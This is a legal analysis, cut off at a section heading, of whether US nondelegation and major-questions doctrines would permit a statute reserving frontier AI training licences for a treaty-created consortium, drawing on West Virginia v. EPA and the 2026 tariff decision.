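# Nondelegation and Major-Questions Limits on Licensing Who May Train Frontier AI in the United States

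## What would the law do, and which limits apply?

Two US legal doctrines would bear on a law requiring a licence to train the most powerful artificial intelligence models, especially if Congress reserved that licence for a single international body. The nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress may hand its lawmaking power to anyone else. The major questions doctrine limits how readily courts will conclude that Congress has given a federal agency a very large power.

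As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a licence to train an AI model, so no court has ruled on such a requirement. Anyone predicting how a court would rule has to start from cases on other subjects, such as coal prices, telephone subsidies and power plants, and argue how far they apply to AI licensing.

### The consortium proposal

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that a single institution be the only one in the world allowed to train AI models above a fixed amount of computing power. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. Countries would found the institution by treaty and share the benefits of its work. Everyone else would be under a moratorium, although companies could still build narrower systems for jobs such as medical imaging or fraud detection. They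 chose to control training rather than the release of finished models because a model may acquire dangerous abilities during training, and an audit afterwards would come too late. A second paper, *Taking control* (2023), combined the same exclusive mandate with a worldwide cap on computing power.

These proposals set their thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^24 operations and expected to lower it over time, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation. A fixed threshold would soon be too high.

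A treaty binds the governments that sign it. For most purposes, it would not affect a company in California until Congress passed a law to carry it out. The proposal depends on such laws. Each member state would order the cloud providers on its territory to refuse training runs above the limit. The United States and a few other countries might even start with moratoriums and agree the treaty later. Hausenloy and colleagues said they were not addressing what legislation this would take. In the United States, that legislation would have to specify who sets the limit, who issues the licence and whether the monopoly can ever end.

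### An example statute

The hypothetical statute below splits the proposal into five clauses so that each can be tested separately against the case law. "The consortium" is the international body that states have created by treaty, "the regulator" is the US federal agency that issues licences, and "frontier training" is training above the threshold in clause 2.

- Clause 1. No one may carry out frontier training in the United States without a licence from the regulator.
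- Clause 2. The threshold for frontier training is 10^26 computing operations. The regulator may update this number.
- Clause 3. Only the consortium is eligible for a licence.
- Clause 4. On thresholds and safety conditions, the regulator must follow the decisions of the consortium's council.
- Clause 5. The regulator may make other developers eligible:
  - (a) when it sees fit; or
  - (b) on finding that conditions listed in the statute hold; or
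  - (c) only after Congress approves by joint resolution.

Clause 5 has three versions because the legal answer may differ between them, though a real statute would contain only one. Version (c) requires what amounts to a new law, because a joint resolution, like a bill, must pass both houses of Congress and go to the president for signature. A "widening" is any decision, by any route, to let in developers other than the consortium.

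Licensing itself is not unusual. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses the term "approval regulation" for systems in which a company must satisfy the government before it may develop or sell something, and it gives aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear reactor permits as models that could extend to AI training. Many companies can apply under those systems, but Clause 3 excludes every applicant except one.

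Clause 4 is even odder, because the council that governs the only licensee also sets the terms of the licence. The council could also lower the ban's threshold, which would prohibit more training by everyone else.

Bills now before Congress would do much less than this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI at the start of December. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The bill closest to clauses 1 and 2, which Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) called this effectively a permit system, with a threshold that the agency could change.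 None of these bills has become law. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

### Four decisions

To ask whether the example statute is constitutional is to ask several things at once. It contains four decisions, and different people make them.

| Decision | Clauses | Who makes it |
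|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | 1, 2 and 4 | Congress at the start; later the regulator, which must follow the council |
| Who is eligible | 3 | Congress |
| On what conditions | 4 | The council, acting through the regulator |
| Who may be added | 5 | (a) The regulator; (b) the regulator, if Congress's conditions hold; (c) Congress |

On its own, clause 2 is an ordinary delegation because Congress sets the initial threshold and lets an expert agency adjust it. Under clause 4, however, if the council votes for 10^25, the regulator must publish that number even if its own engineers think it is a mistake. The threshold would nominally be a US regulation, and a company that broke it would face US penalties, but a body outside the US government would have chosen it.

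The constitutional rules depend on who decides. When Congress makes a decision itself, as it does in clause 3, it transfers no power, so a challenger must find another objection. When Congress leaves the decision to a federal agency, it must give the agency guidance. When it gives the decision to someone outside the government, a federal agency must also keep control of the outcome. A court could therefore accept the consortium's monopoly and still reject the council's power over thresholds, or the reverse.

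### Congress, agencies and courts

Congress makes federal law by passing bills, which the president signs or vetoes. It seldom settles every detail, because facts change and legislators lack the time or the expertise, so it often directs an agency to fill in the rest. Agencies, most of which are in the executive branch, can write rules with the force of law, grant or refuse licences, and impose penalties, but only where a statute gives them the power. Courts become involved when someone with a stake in the matter sues.

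Suppose a company applies for a licence for a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, and the regulator refuses because clause 3 reserves licences for the consortium. The company could challenge the refusal in court on two grounds. It could argue that the regulator has misread the statute and that Congress never gave it the power to refuse. Or it could accept that Congress gave the regulator that power and argue that the Constitution forbade Congress to do so.

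The consequences also differ. If the regulator has misread the statute, Congress can fix this by passing a clearer one. If the statute itself is unconstitutional, clearer wording won't be enough, and Congress has to change what power it delegates or to whom. In this example, the argument that the regulator misread the statute would fail because clause 3 is very clear. The argument would be stronger after a widening under clause 5(b), because a rival or the consortium could argue that the listed conditions were not met.

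### Three limits

The nondelegation doctrine comes from the opening of Article I of the Constitution, which gives all federal legislative powers to Congress. Congress may not pass those powers on, but it may leave an agency discretion in carrying out a statute if it supplies an "intelligible principle" that makes clear the general policy the agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its authority. The Supreme Court has so far applied this test flexibly. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), cites a law that met the test by telling an official to set "fair and equitable" prices.

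The private nondelegation doctrine is a stricter rule for people and organisations outside the government. They may assist a federal agency, but only as its subordinates, under its authority and supervision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court explained that the ordinary doctrine bars agencies from legislating, while the private doctrine bars non-governmental entities from governing. The consortium is outside the US government, but countries founded it by treaty, so it is hardly a private business. Which test a court would apply to it is an open question.

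Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. Courts assume that Congress does not grant extraordinary powers in vague or modest language. The doctrine is older than its name, which first appeared in a Supreme Court majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power plants. The Congressional Research Service noted in *The Major Questions Doctrine* (2022) that the Court had not clearly explained how significant a question must be for the doctrine to apply, or how clear the authorization must be.

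Under Chevron deference, named for a 1984 case, a court first asked whether the statute settled the point in dispute. If it did not, the court generally had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). According to SCOTUSblog's page on the case, the Court held that judges must use independent judgment to decide whether an agency has stayed within its powers, and that they no longer have to defer to the agency just because a statute is ambiguous.

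Of these, only the nondelegation doctrine, in both its ordinary and private forms, limits what Congress may enact. The major questions doctrine and courts' independent reading of statutes since 2024 affect only how courts interpret what Congress has enacted. An agency can lose under either, but Congress can then pass a clearer statute.

A statute can pass either the major questions test or the nondelegation test and fail the other. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a federal rule that would have imposed vaccination or testing on much of the American workforce. Justice Gorsuch wrote in a concurrence that even if Congress had clearly authorized the rule, the authorization would probably have been an unconstitutional delegation. According to the Congressional Research Service, he reasoned that the statute put no meaningful restriction on the agency. His concurrence is not binding, but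 its reasoning fits clause 5(a) well. The words "when it sees fit" make clear that Congress meant to let the regulator widen the law's reach, which helps against a major questions objection, but they give the regulator no guidance on when to do so. If Congress had left out clause 5 and the regulator had claimed an implied power to license other developers, the dispute would instead be about whether the statute granted that power at all.

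The example statute is more explicit than many real ones would be. In Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), two former Federal Communications Commission officials who had worked on the Telecommunications Act of 1996 recalled that its ambiguities were essential to getting the votes. They recognized that Congress could instead write out every power that a court might call major, but doubted that such a bill could pass. An AI law would face the same pressure, since legislators could agree more easily on a vague clause about "appropriate" licensees than on clause 3.

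The National Constitution Center, a museum and educational institution in Philadelphia, describes the major questions doctrine as one way the Court protects the values behind nondelegation, by reading statutes narrowly instead of striking them down. According to a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the Court's interest in a tougher nondelegation doctrine seems to be fading, most likely because the end of Chevron deference and the rise of major questions have already addressed the majority's concerns about excessive delegation. If that is right, how a licensing statute fares in court would depend more on its exact wording than on the older constitutional argument, at least for decisions that stay with a federal agency. Wording would matter less for clause 4, because its language is already clear and the problem is who holds the power.

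## When must Congress speak clearly?

The U.S. Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) gives the fullest account of when an agency needs clear authorization from Congress. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost because it had based a very large policy on a few general words in a 1970 statute. The example statute would be new, and its first and third clauses are explicit. How much that helps depends on exactly why EPA lost.

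### The power plant case

The Clean Air Act directs EPA to limit pollution from power plants. Under section 111, the agency first identifies the "best system of emission reduction" that has been shown to work in practice, taking account of cost, energy needs and other effects. It then calculates how far emissions would fall if plants used that system and sets the limit accordingly. For existing plants, EPA acts under subsection 111(d), which covers only pollutants that the Act's two main programmes leave out. EPA had used the subsection a handful of times since 1970, for pollutants such as acid mist from sulphuric acid production and landfill gases.

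In 2015 EPA issued the Clean Power Plan, which covered carbon dioxide from existing coal and gas plants. Because better equipment at coal plants would have cut emissions only slightly, the agency also included moving electricity generation from coal to natural gas, and from both to wind and solar, in the "best system". No existing coal plant could have met the limit just by running more cleanly. Its owner would have had to produce less electricity, invest in cleaner generation, or buy credits from someone who had cut emissions further. EPA projected that coal's share of US electricity could fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030.

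The plan never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016, the Trump administration repealed it in 2019, and an appeals court threw out the repeal in 2021. The Supreme Court then held, by six votes to three, that the plan went beyond EPA's powers.

Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion has two steps. He first considered whether this was an extraordinary case, in which judges should hesitate before concluding that Congress meant to grant the power claimed, and concluded that it was. EPA was claiming the power to decide how much of the country's electricity should come from coal, which meant weighing energy prices and grid reliability against the climate. The agency had told Congress in a budget request that such work needed expertise it had not traditionally required. It had found the power in a little-used subsection, after four decades of basing limits on what an individual plant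 could achieve. Congress had also repeatedly considered and rejected similar schemes.

Because Roberts classed the case as extraordinary, EPA needed clear congressional authorization, not just a plausible reading of the statute. He accepted that the word "system" could cover a shift between energy sources, but he called it "an empty vessel" because it could also cover almost anything else that reduced emissions. He did not decide whether EPA must always limit itself to measures at individual plants.

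### Kagan's dissent

Justice Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, argued that Congress had already been clear when it chose the word "system", which plainly covers a great deal and so is broad rather than vague. Other parts of the Act supported her reading. Many confine EPA to "technology", and in 1977 Congress required a "technological" system for new plants but left that word out for existing ones. The Act's acid rain programme even uses "system" for emissions trading, one of the methods in EPA's plan.

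She also denied that earlier cases had depended on size. In each of them, she wrote, an agency had acted outside its field and its reading had clashed with the rest of the statute. Neither was true of an environmental regulator limiting pollution from power plants. The plan also turned out not to be very big, since the power industry beat its emissions target without it, mostly by making the same shift away from coal. By her account, a much more traditional-sounding rule requiring carbon capture equipment would have moved far more generation away from coal than the plan would have.

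Her broadest argument was that Congress writes such provisions so that an expert agency can respond to problems nobody foresaw, including large ones. If judges demand specific words for every large step, Congress loses that option. The argument applies well to a training threshold, since nobody drafting one today can know what a run of 10^26 operations will produce in five years.

Roberts replied that the limits Kagan relied on, such as cost and energy needs, only showed how much power EPA was claiming, because the agency would have to judge how high prices could go. He also saw an obvious difference between a rule that happens to lose coal some customers and one that sets coal's market share in advance. But he barely contested the dictionary meaning of "system". He and Kagan disagreed about whether a broad word is enough to authorize a rule with such large consequences.

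### The earlier cases and the factors

Roberts presented the doctrine as a summary of what the Court had already been doing. Four of the decisions he cited show the pattern.

| Case | What the agency claimed | Words it relied on | What weighed against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) | Power to regulate, and even ban, tobacco | "drugs" and "devices" | It had denied having this power for decades, and Congress had passed separate tobacco laws |
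| *Utility Air v. EPA* (2014) | Power to require permits from millions of small sources, such as hotels | "air pollutant" | These sources had never needed such permits |
| *Alabama Realtors* (2021) | Power to halt evictions nationwide during the pandemic | measures "necessary" to stop disease spreading | The step had no precedent, and Congress had not extended its own moratorium |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | Power to require vaccination or testing for 84 million workers | authority over workplace hazards | The agency had done nothing similar in half a century |

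All four agencies claimed a power of great economic or political weight. Some cases also involved a power new to the agency, an old or minor provision, or a step that Congress had declined to take itself. In his concurrence in the power plant case, Justice Gorsuch explained what gives a power that weight. He would apply the doctrine when an agency tries to settle an issue the country is still debating, regulate a significant part of the economy, or make private parties spend billions of dollars. He added that it may apply when an agency moves into matters states usually govern, and that judges should be wary when the subject lies outside the agency's expertise.

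EPA's plan had all of these features, so the case did not show whether one would be enough. Notice & Comment, discussing the Court's 2026 tariff decision, concluded that most of the justices require more than significance before applying the doctrine. A new licensing statute would be significant, but it might have none of the other features.

### Two theories of the doctrine

Gorsuch, joined in 2022 by Justice Alito, treats the doctrine as a clear statement rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Clear Statement Rules, Textualism, and the Administrative State* (2023) defines such a rule as a presumption that courts should not read a statute in a certain way unless Congress clearly required it. Courts have long used similar presumptions, such as the one against reading a law as retroactive. Gorsuch's version protects Congress's legislative power under Article I. He traced it to an 1897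 case in which a railway regulator claimed the power to set prices and the Court refused to infer such an important power from doubtful language.

On this theory, an agency can lose even when it offers the most natural reading of a statute. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, a commentary in the *California Law Review*, describes Gorsuch's purpose as loading the dice against the executive. He favors this because the Constitution makes legislation difficult, and he believes that difficulty produces lasting laws with broad support. If agencies could settle major issues by relying on loosely worded statutes, the law could change with every new administration.

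Justice Barrett set out a different theory in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), a case about student loans. She wrote that the doctrine "situates text in context" (quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy). In her example, a parent hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun, and the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel (reproduced in Notice & Comment). The words of the instruction cover the trip, but Barrett argues that people don't normally hand over such large decisions so casually. If the family regularly sent its babysitters on such trips, however, the same instruction might be enough.

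Ordinary readers may not share her intuition. In a survey of roughly 500 people reported by the Volokh Conspiracy, only 8% thought the trip violated the parent's instruction, although respondents considered it less reasonable than at least one alternative. The result favours Kagan's view that people understand broad instructions broadly, though a survey about babysitting can't settle how to read a statute.

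The Court has not settled on either theory. When it struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026, only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. Barrett said that the version of the doctrine she supports is ordinary interpretation, and the law professor Ronald Levin, in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), called her support "nominal at best". Writing in July, he expected the doctrine to survive but to matter less than it had seemed to. The justices hold at least four distinct versions of it, according to *Major Questions Doctrine*, a Federalist Society event on the decision.

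Gorsuch and Barrett would probably agree about clauses 1 and 3 of the example statute, which leave little to interpret. They could disagree about clause 2, which lets the regulator "update" the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose two years later the regulator lowers it to 10^24 to keep pace with better algorithms. This makes the work of dozens more companies illegal, and they sue.

Challengers have a good argument on Gorsuch's theory. Billions of dollars may be at stake, "update" is a modest word, and Congress never said that the regulator could cut the threshold a hundredfold. In a 1994 telephone case, *MCI v. AT&T*, the Court held that a power to "modify" requirements allowed only moderate changes. The regulator has the better case on Barrett's theory, because a reader who knows that algorithms improve would expect any update to lower the threshold, perhaps by a lot. If the regulator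 instead chose 10^20 to stop most machine learning, it would probably lose on either theory.

In the power plant case, EPA pointed to other parts of the Clean Air Act that allow emissions trading. Roberts answered that in those programmes Congress had either set the cap or tied it to a scientific measure of safe air, whereas EPA wanted to set the cap at whatever level it saw fit. Clause 2 could face the same objection, because it starts from a number that Congress chose but doesn't say how far the regulator may move it or by what measure. Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding a minimum or by tying changes to tested abilities.

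### The critics and the replies

Most academic commentary on the doctrine has been critical. Levin's longer article, *The Major Questions Doctrine: Unfounded, Unbounded, and Confounded*, begins with the precedents. It points out that about nine-tenths of the opinion in the tobacco case was ordinary statutory interpretation, which led the Court to conclude that Congress had already denied the agency the power it claimed. The importance of the issue was one supporting reason among several. In early cases, the Court used importance only as a reason not to defer to the agency, and it later turned importance into a presumption against the agency without acknowledging the change.

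Kagan made the same complaint, and Roberts answered that the Court had already referred in its tobacco opinion to "extraordinary cases" in which judges may hesitate over a reading they would otherwise accept. Levin's account of the history is more convincing, because the passage Roberts quoted is about deference. But that shows only that the rule is newer than the majority claimed. The Court applied it again a year later, in the student loan case.

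Levin's second objection is that Gorsuch's constitutional argument can't explain why only major questions get special treatment. If Article I forbids Congress from handing over its legislative power, the ban should apply to small rules as well as large ones. Gorsuch relies on an 1825 opinion in which Chief Justice Marshall separated "important subjects", which Congress must settle itself, from details that others may fill in. That gives Gorsuch a basis for distinguishing major questions from minor ones, although he concedes that people can argue about where the line falls.

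Leske (2026), in *More Major Questions Hypocrisy*, attacks the same argument on historical grounds. The justices who defend the doctrine usually claim to follow the Constitution's original meaning, yet its text states no limit on delegation, and the first Congress delegated freely. In one of Kagan's examples, the first Congress let the executive design a licensing scheme for trade with Native American tribes, and hardly anyone objected on nondelegation grounds. Leske also argues that the doctrine transfers power to judges, although its defenders say it protects Congress. Gorsuch has cited a list of scholars who read the founding-era evidence differently, and in 2026 he defended the doctrine as "pro-Congress". That defence has some merit, because an agency that wins in court on loose wording keeps a power that Congress can remove only by passing another law, which the president may veto.

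Some of the doctrine's sympathisers also find its limits unclear. The Cato Institute's *West Virginia v. EPA: Some Answers about Major Questions* endorses the Court's wariness of new programmes under old statutes, but it faults Roberts for saying too little about the statute's text and giving lower courts little guidance. For someone drafting an AI law, the lack of guidance is the most practical criticism, because drafters who can't tell in advance which powers a court will call major have to spell out every power that might qualify.

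Like the two former officials who wrote for Brookings, Levin doubts that Congress can be relied on to do that. Gorsuch replies that the framers made legislating difficult on purpose. Congress did respond to the power plant decision. Doniger, in *West Virginia, the Inflation Reduction Act, and the Future of Climate Policy*, recounts that it amended the Clean Air Act six weeks later, in a bill whose drafters had anticipated the Court's demand for clearer words. One quick response doesn't show that Congress could do the same for AI, but it is a useful precedent for a statute written with the doctrine in mind.

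### The example statute on the day it is passed

The example statute would have enormous economic and political significance on its first day, since it would bar every American AI company from frontier training. But the other warning signs would be missing. The regulator would be using a power that Congress had just created, in the statute's opening clause, for the problem Congress meant it to address. Because Congress would have acted, nobody could say that the regulator was getting around Congress's refusal to act. If most justices do require more than significance, a court might never demand clear authorization.

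If it did, clause 1 should satisfy it, because the clause states what is forbidden, who may permit it and by what means. Roberts accepted at the end of his opinion that a decision of this magnitude may rest with Congress or with an agency acting under a clear delegation from it. Gorsuch's tests also support the clause, since the statute is recent, it addresses this problem directly, and Congress would presumably staff the regulator for the job. Clause 3 is safer still, because a regulator that turns away everyone but the consortium is carrying out a choice that Congress made. These are inferences, but they hold under Gorsuch's, Barrett's and Kagan's theories.

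Disputes could still arise over words that look harmless, such as Clause 1's reference to training "in the United States". A company in California might direct a training run on rented computers in Norway. If the regulator treated that as training in the United States, it would be claiming control over a large foreign industry based on a phrase that most readers would take to mean where the computers are.

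A looser statute would invite many more challenges. If Congress added a clause allowing the regulator to take "such measures as are necessary" to prevent unlicensed training, the regulator might order chip makers to build tracking devices into their products, or forbid researchers to publish more efficient algorithms. Both would help to prevent unlicensed training, just as halting evictions may have helped to slow a disease in *Alabama Realtors*. But the health agency in that case had relied on almost the same wording, and the Court called it a "wafer-thin reed". The regulator could more safely use the clause for modest steps, such as requiring data centres to keep records.

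The phrase "other qualified entities" would cause a different problem. If clause 3 opened licences to "the consortium and other qualified entities", and the regulator licensed a commercial laboratory in its first month, opponents would argue that Congress would not have used such a general phrase to end the monopoly at the centre of its statute. Gorsuch would probably want a clearer sign that Congress meant to admit commercial rivals. Barrett would look at the rest of the statute. Clause 4, under which the safety rules come from the consortium's council, would suggest to her that Congress did not expect the consortium's competitors to hold licences, although provisions on fees and inspections for several licensees would suggest that it did.

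In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Supreme Court considered a statute that let the Attorney General withdraw doctors' registrations to prescribe controlled drugs if they were "inconsistent with the public interest". He claimed that this let him act against doctors who prescribed drugs for assisted suicide, which Oregon allowed. The Court refused to find so broad a power in such general language. If an AI licensing statute relied on "the public interest" or "appropriate" applicants, courts might likewise refuse to let the regulator use those words to settle a contested national question.

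The risk also grows the longer a power goes unused. In the power plant case, Roberts counted EPA's decades of narrower practice heavily against it, treating a long failure to claim a power as evidence that the agency never had it. A regulator that had used its "necessary measures" clause only for record-keeping for twenty years would have trouble then using it to shut down data centres.

Congress could list the measures it wants to authorize, including orders to cloud providers, inspections and shutdowns. That would answer the major questions objection to those measures but make unlisted ones harder to defend, because judges often infer from a detailed list that Congress left the rest out deliberately.

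## Do national security and foreign affairs loosen the limits?

The example statute would carry out a treaty on a dangerous technology, so government lawyers would defend it as a national security and foreign-affairs measure. They would argue that in those fields Congress may delegate more freely and judges should read statutes more generously. Courts have accepted versions of this argument since 1936. But in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court justices disagreed about how far it goes, and no answer won a majority.

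### The arms embargo case

In 1934, Congress allowed President Franklin Roosevelt to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he first consulted other governments in the Americas and found that a ban might help restore peace. Prosecutors later charged the Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had unlawfully given the president its lawmaking power.

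Curtiss-Wright had some reason to hope its challenge to the arms embargo would succeed, because a year earlier the Supreme Court had struck down two delegations in a domestic economic recovery law. But in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936) the Court upheld the embargo. Justice Sutherland was willing to assume that the same delegation would have been invalid in domestic affairs. He reasoned that foreign affairs were different because the president negotiates with other governments, has information that Congress lacks, and needs more discretion than a domestic statute could give. Sutherland also described the president as the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations, with powers that do not depend on a statute.

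Government lawyers have relied on that last passage ever since, although the case did not depend on it because Congress had authorized the embargo. Later decisions narrowed it. In 1952 the Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and Justice Robert Jackson noted in a concurrence that much of the 1936 opinion was unnecessary to its result. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) the Court declined to read the opinion as freeing presidents from Congress's control in foreign affairs.

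Sutherland's narrower point about delegation has held up better. Jackson accepted it, and in *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), a case about travel to Cuba, the Court wrote that Congress must delegate in broader terms in foreign affairs than in domestic matters, but still can't give the executive unlimited choice. In an earlier passport case, *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Court had read a broad statute narrowly because the State Department was using it to stop suspected communists from travelling. So judges have not always been lenient when a foreign-affairs law restricts what Americans may do, as clause 1 would.

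Justice Gorsuch read the embargo case even more narrowly in his 2026 concurrence. He pointed out that the law covered one class of goods and two countries, and that the president could act only after consulting other governments and making a finding of fact. A law that gives that much guidance would probably pass the ordinary nondelegation test today. On this reading, the case gives some support to clause 5(b), which also makes the regulator's power depend on findings, but very little to clause 5(a), which lets the regulator widen eligibility when it sees fit.

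### The tariff case

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president who declares a national emergency over an unusual threat from abroad restrict dealings in foreign-owned property. The Act combines nine verbs, such as "regulate" and "prohibit", with eleven kinds of dealing, such as "importation". In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He then imposed tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, and at one point most Chinese goods faced a total rate of 145%.

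The president's lawyers conceded that he has no tariff power of his own in peacetime. They relied entirely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), so the Supreme Court had to decide whether the power to "regulate" the "importation" of goods includes a power to tax them. The Court held, six to three, that it does not.

The majority's reasons were mostly about language. The government could not name any other federal statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. It conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission cannot tax share trading, which Congress has told it to regulate. IEEPA also applies the same verbs to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made the Act partly unconstitutional. Justice Kagan calculated in her separate opinion that the Act's nine verbs and eleven kinds of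 dealing make 99 possible powers, and that none of the 98 besides the one in dispute raises revenue.

All six justices joined the parts of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that interpret these words, but they split three to three over the major questions doctrine.

| Justices | Did IEEPA authorize the tariffs? | Position on the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, with no exception for emergencies or for tariffs as foreign affairs |
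| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because ordinary interpretation gives the same result |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It does not apply to foreign affairs, and IEEPA is clear enough even if it does |

The government had asked for an exception for emergency statutes, arguing that Congress writes them broadly on purpose. Roberts answered that the Court had already rejected nearly the same argument in the student loan case, and that an emergency can be a pretext for taking over Congress's powers. The first emergency that a president declared under IEEPA, over the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force more than forty years later. If an AI regulator claimed unwritten powers after a dangerous training run, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would presumably reject the claim for the same reasons.

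Roberts was more cautious about foreign affairs. He accepted that Congress may well intend to give presidents flexibility in many foreign-affairs and security statutes, but he thought this had little bearing on tariffs because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone. He expressly set aside other powers that touch on foreign relations, so the decision doesn't settle whether the doctrine applies to a law that carries out an arms control treaty, or one on AI.

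### Kavanaugh's exception and Gorsuch's test

Justice Kavanaugh firmly supports the major questions doctrine in domestic cases, but he argues that it should not apply to foreign affairs under either of the main theories behind it. If the doctrine exists to back up the limits on delegation, there is little need for it in a field where those limits are already loose. If it reflects how Congress usually writes laws, it gives the wrong answer in foreign affairs, where Congress usually intends to write broad laws and does so. He had made this second point in his 2025 concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, writing that the doctrine does not match Congress's ordinary intentions on national security or foreign policy.

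He gave two examples of what the doctrine might have prevented. After the September 11 attacks, Congress authorized "necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Court found that these words allowed the military to detain an American who had fought with the Taliban, although they do not mention detention. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the hostages, though it acknowledged that no statute specifically authorized this.

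Gorsuch replied that in both cases the president had his own constitutional powers, as commander in chief or in settling claims with another government. He would not apply the doctrine when a president uses only such powers, and he accepted that it may have less force when the president's powers overlap with those of Congress. When all the power comes from Congress, he would apply the doctrine as usual, whatever the president's purpose.

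He also asked how Kavanaugh's exception could be limited. Climate change is a global problem that affects migration and war, so was the power plant case a foreign-affairs case? Were the pandemic cases? AI raises the same problem. People anywhere in the world can use, copy or steal a model trained in Texas, so nearly every AI rule has some foreign-policy purpose. If such a purpose were enough to trigger the exception, the doctrine would hardly ever apply to AI.

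Kavanaugh objected that Gorsuch's test would be chaotic because nobody has settled which foreign-affairs powers belong to the president independently. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, sees some force in this objection, since a court might have to decide a hard constitutional question before it could interpret the statute. He still finds Gorsuch's approach easier to apply in advance than Justice Barrett's, which depends on the whole context of each statute. The tariff case was easy under Gorsuch's test because the government had conceded that the president had no independent power to impose the tariffs, but it probably wouldn't make the same concession about AI.

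In a footnote, Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs: the three dissenters and the three who do not accept the doctrine. He also doubted that Roberts's three-justice opinion on this point binds later courts. The count is correct, but the two groups reached opposite conclusions in the tariff case when they interpreted the same two words without the doctrine.

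Their votes could matter for clause 2. Suppose again that companies sue over a cut in the threshold to 10^24 operations. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson would read "update" in the ordinary way whether or not the case involved foreign affairs, and Kagan's past opinions suggest that she would read it broadly. Kavanaugh and Alito would drop the major questions doctrine only if they classed the statute as a foreign-affairs law. That classification would therefore matter most to justices who ruled for the president on tariffs but have applied the doctrine to domestic agencies.

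Lower courts have had little guidance in the meantime. According to *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, a federal court in Pennsylvania used the doctrine to reject the Trump administration's claim that it could detain all undocumented immigrants without bond hearings. Immigration has obvious links to foreign affairs, so at least one judge has applied the doctrine despite such links.

### Thomas and the limits on delegation

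Justice Thomas joined Kavanaugh's dissent and added a theory about the nondelegation doctrine. He argues that the doctrine limits only the delegation of "core legislative power", meaning the power to make rules under which the government can take away someone's life, liberty or property. In his view, Congress may delegate its other powers as broadly as it likes. These include raising armies, granting copyrights and regulating foreign trade, many of which had belonged to the British Crown.

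Thomas argued that importing goods was a privilege in the founding era, not a right. He relied heavily on early practice, including the licensing scheme for trade with Native American tribes that Kagan had also cited. In 1794 Congress let the president keep all ships in port whenever Congress was out of session and he thought public safety required it.

Gorsuch answered that Article I gives Congress "all legislative Powers" and lists them without sorting them into two kinds. He also cited debates in which early members of Congress objected to delegations that did not affect life, liberty or property, such as a proposal to let the president choose postal routes. The early statutes support Thomas more strongly than these debates support Gorsuch, because they record what Congress did. But no other justice joined Thomas's opinion, and the Court has never limited the nondelegation doctrine in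 this way.

Although Thomas's theory is very permissive about tariffs, it could be unusually strict about AI training. He treats regulating interstate commerce as a core legislative power, and he would not let Congress delegate it, however clearly the statute did so. A company that trains a model on its own computers in Ohio is using its own property. If the regulator lowers the threshold under clause 2, and the company then faces fines for a run that had been legal, the regulator has made the kind of rule that Thomas reserves for Congress. The government could answer that Congress created the ban and the regulator only adjusts a number, but that would be hard to maintain if the regulator cut the threshold a hundredfold.

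Kavanaugh believes the nondelegation doctrine applies more loosely to foreign affairs, and he cited *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), in which the Court upheld President Ford's fees on imported oil. The statute let the president act only as far as he thought necessary to stop imports from threatening national security, and the Court found that guidance sufficient. Gorsuch would loosen the nondelegation doctrine only where the president has relevant powers of his own, as he would the major-questions doctrine. No justice based a vote on nondelegation in the tariff case, so these are individual views.

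### Does a treaty make a difference?

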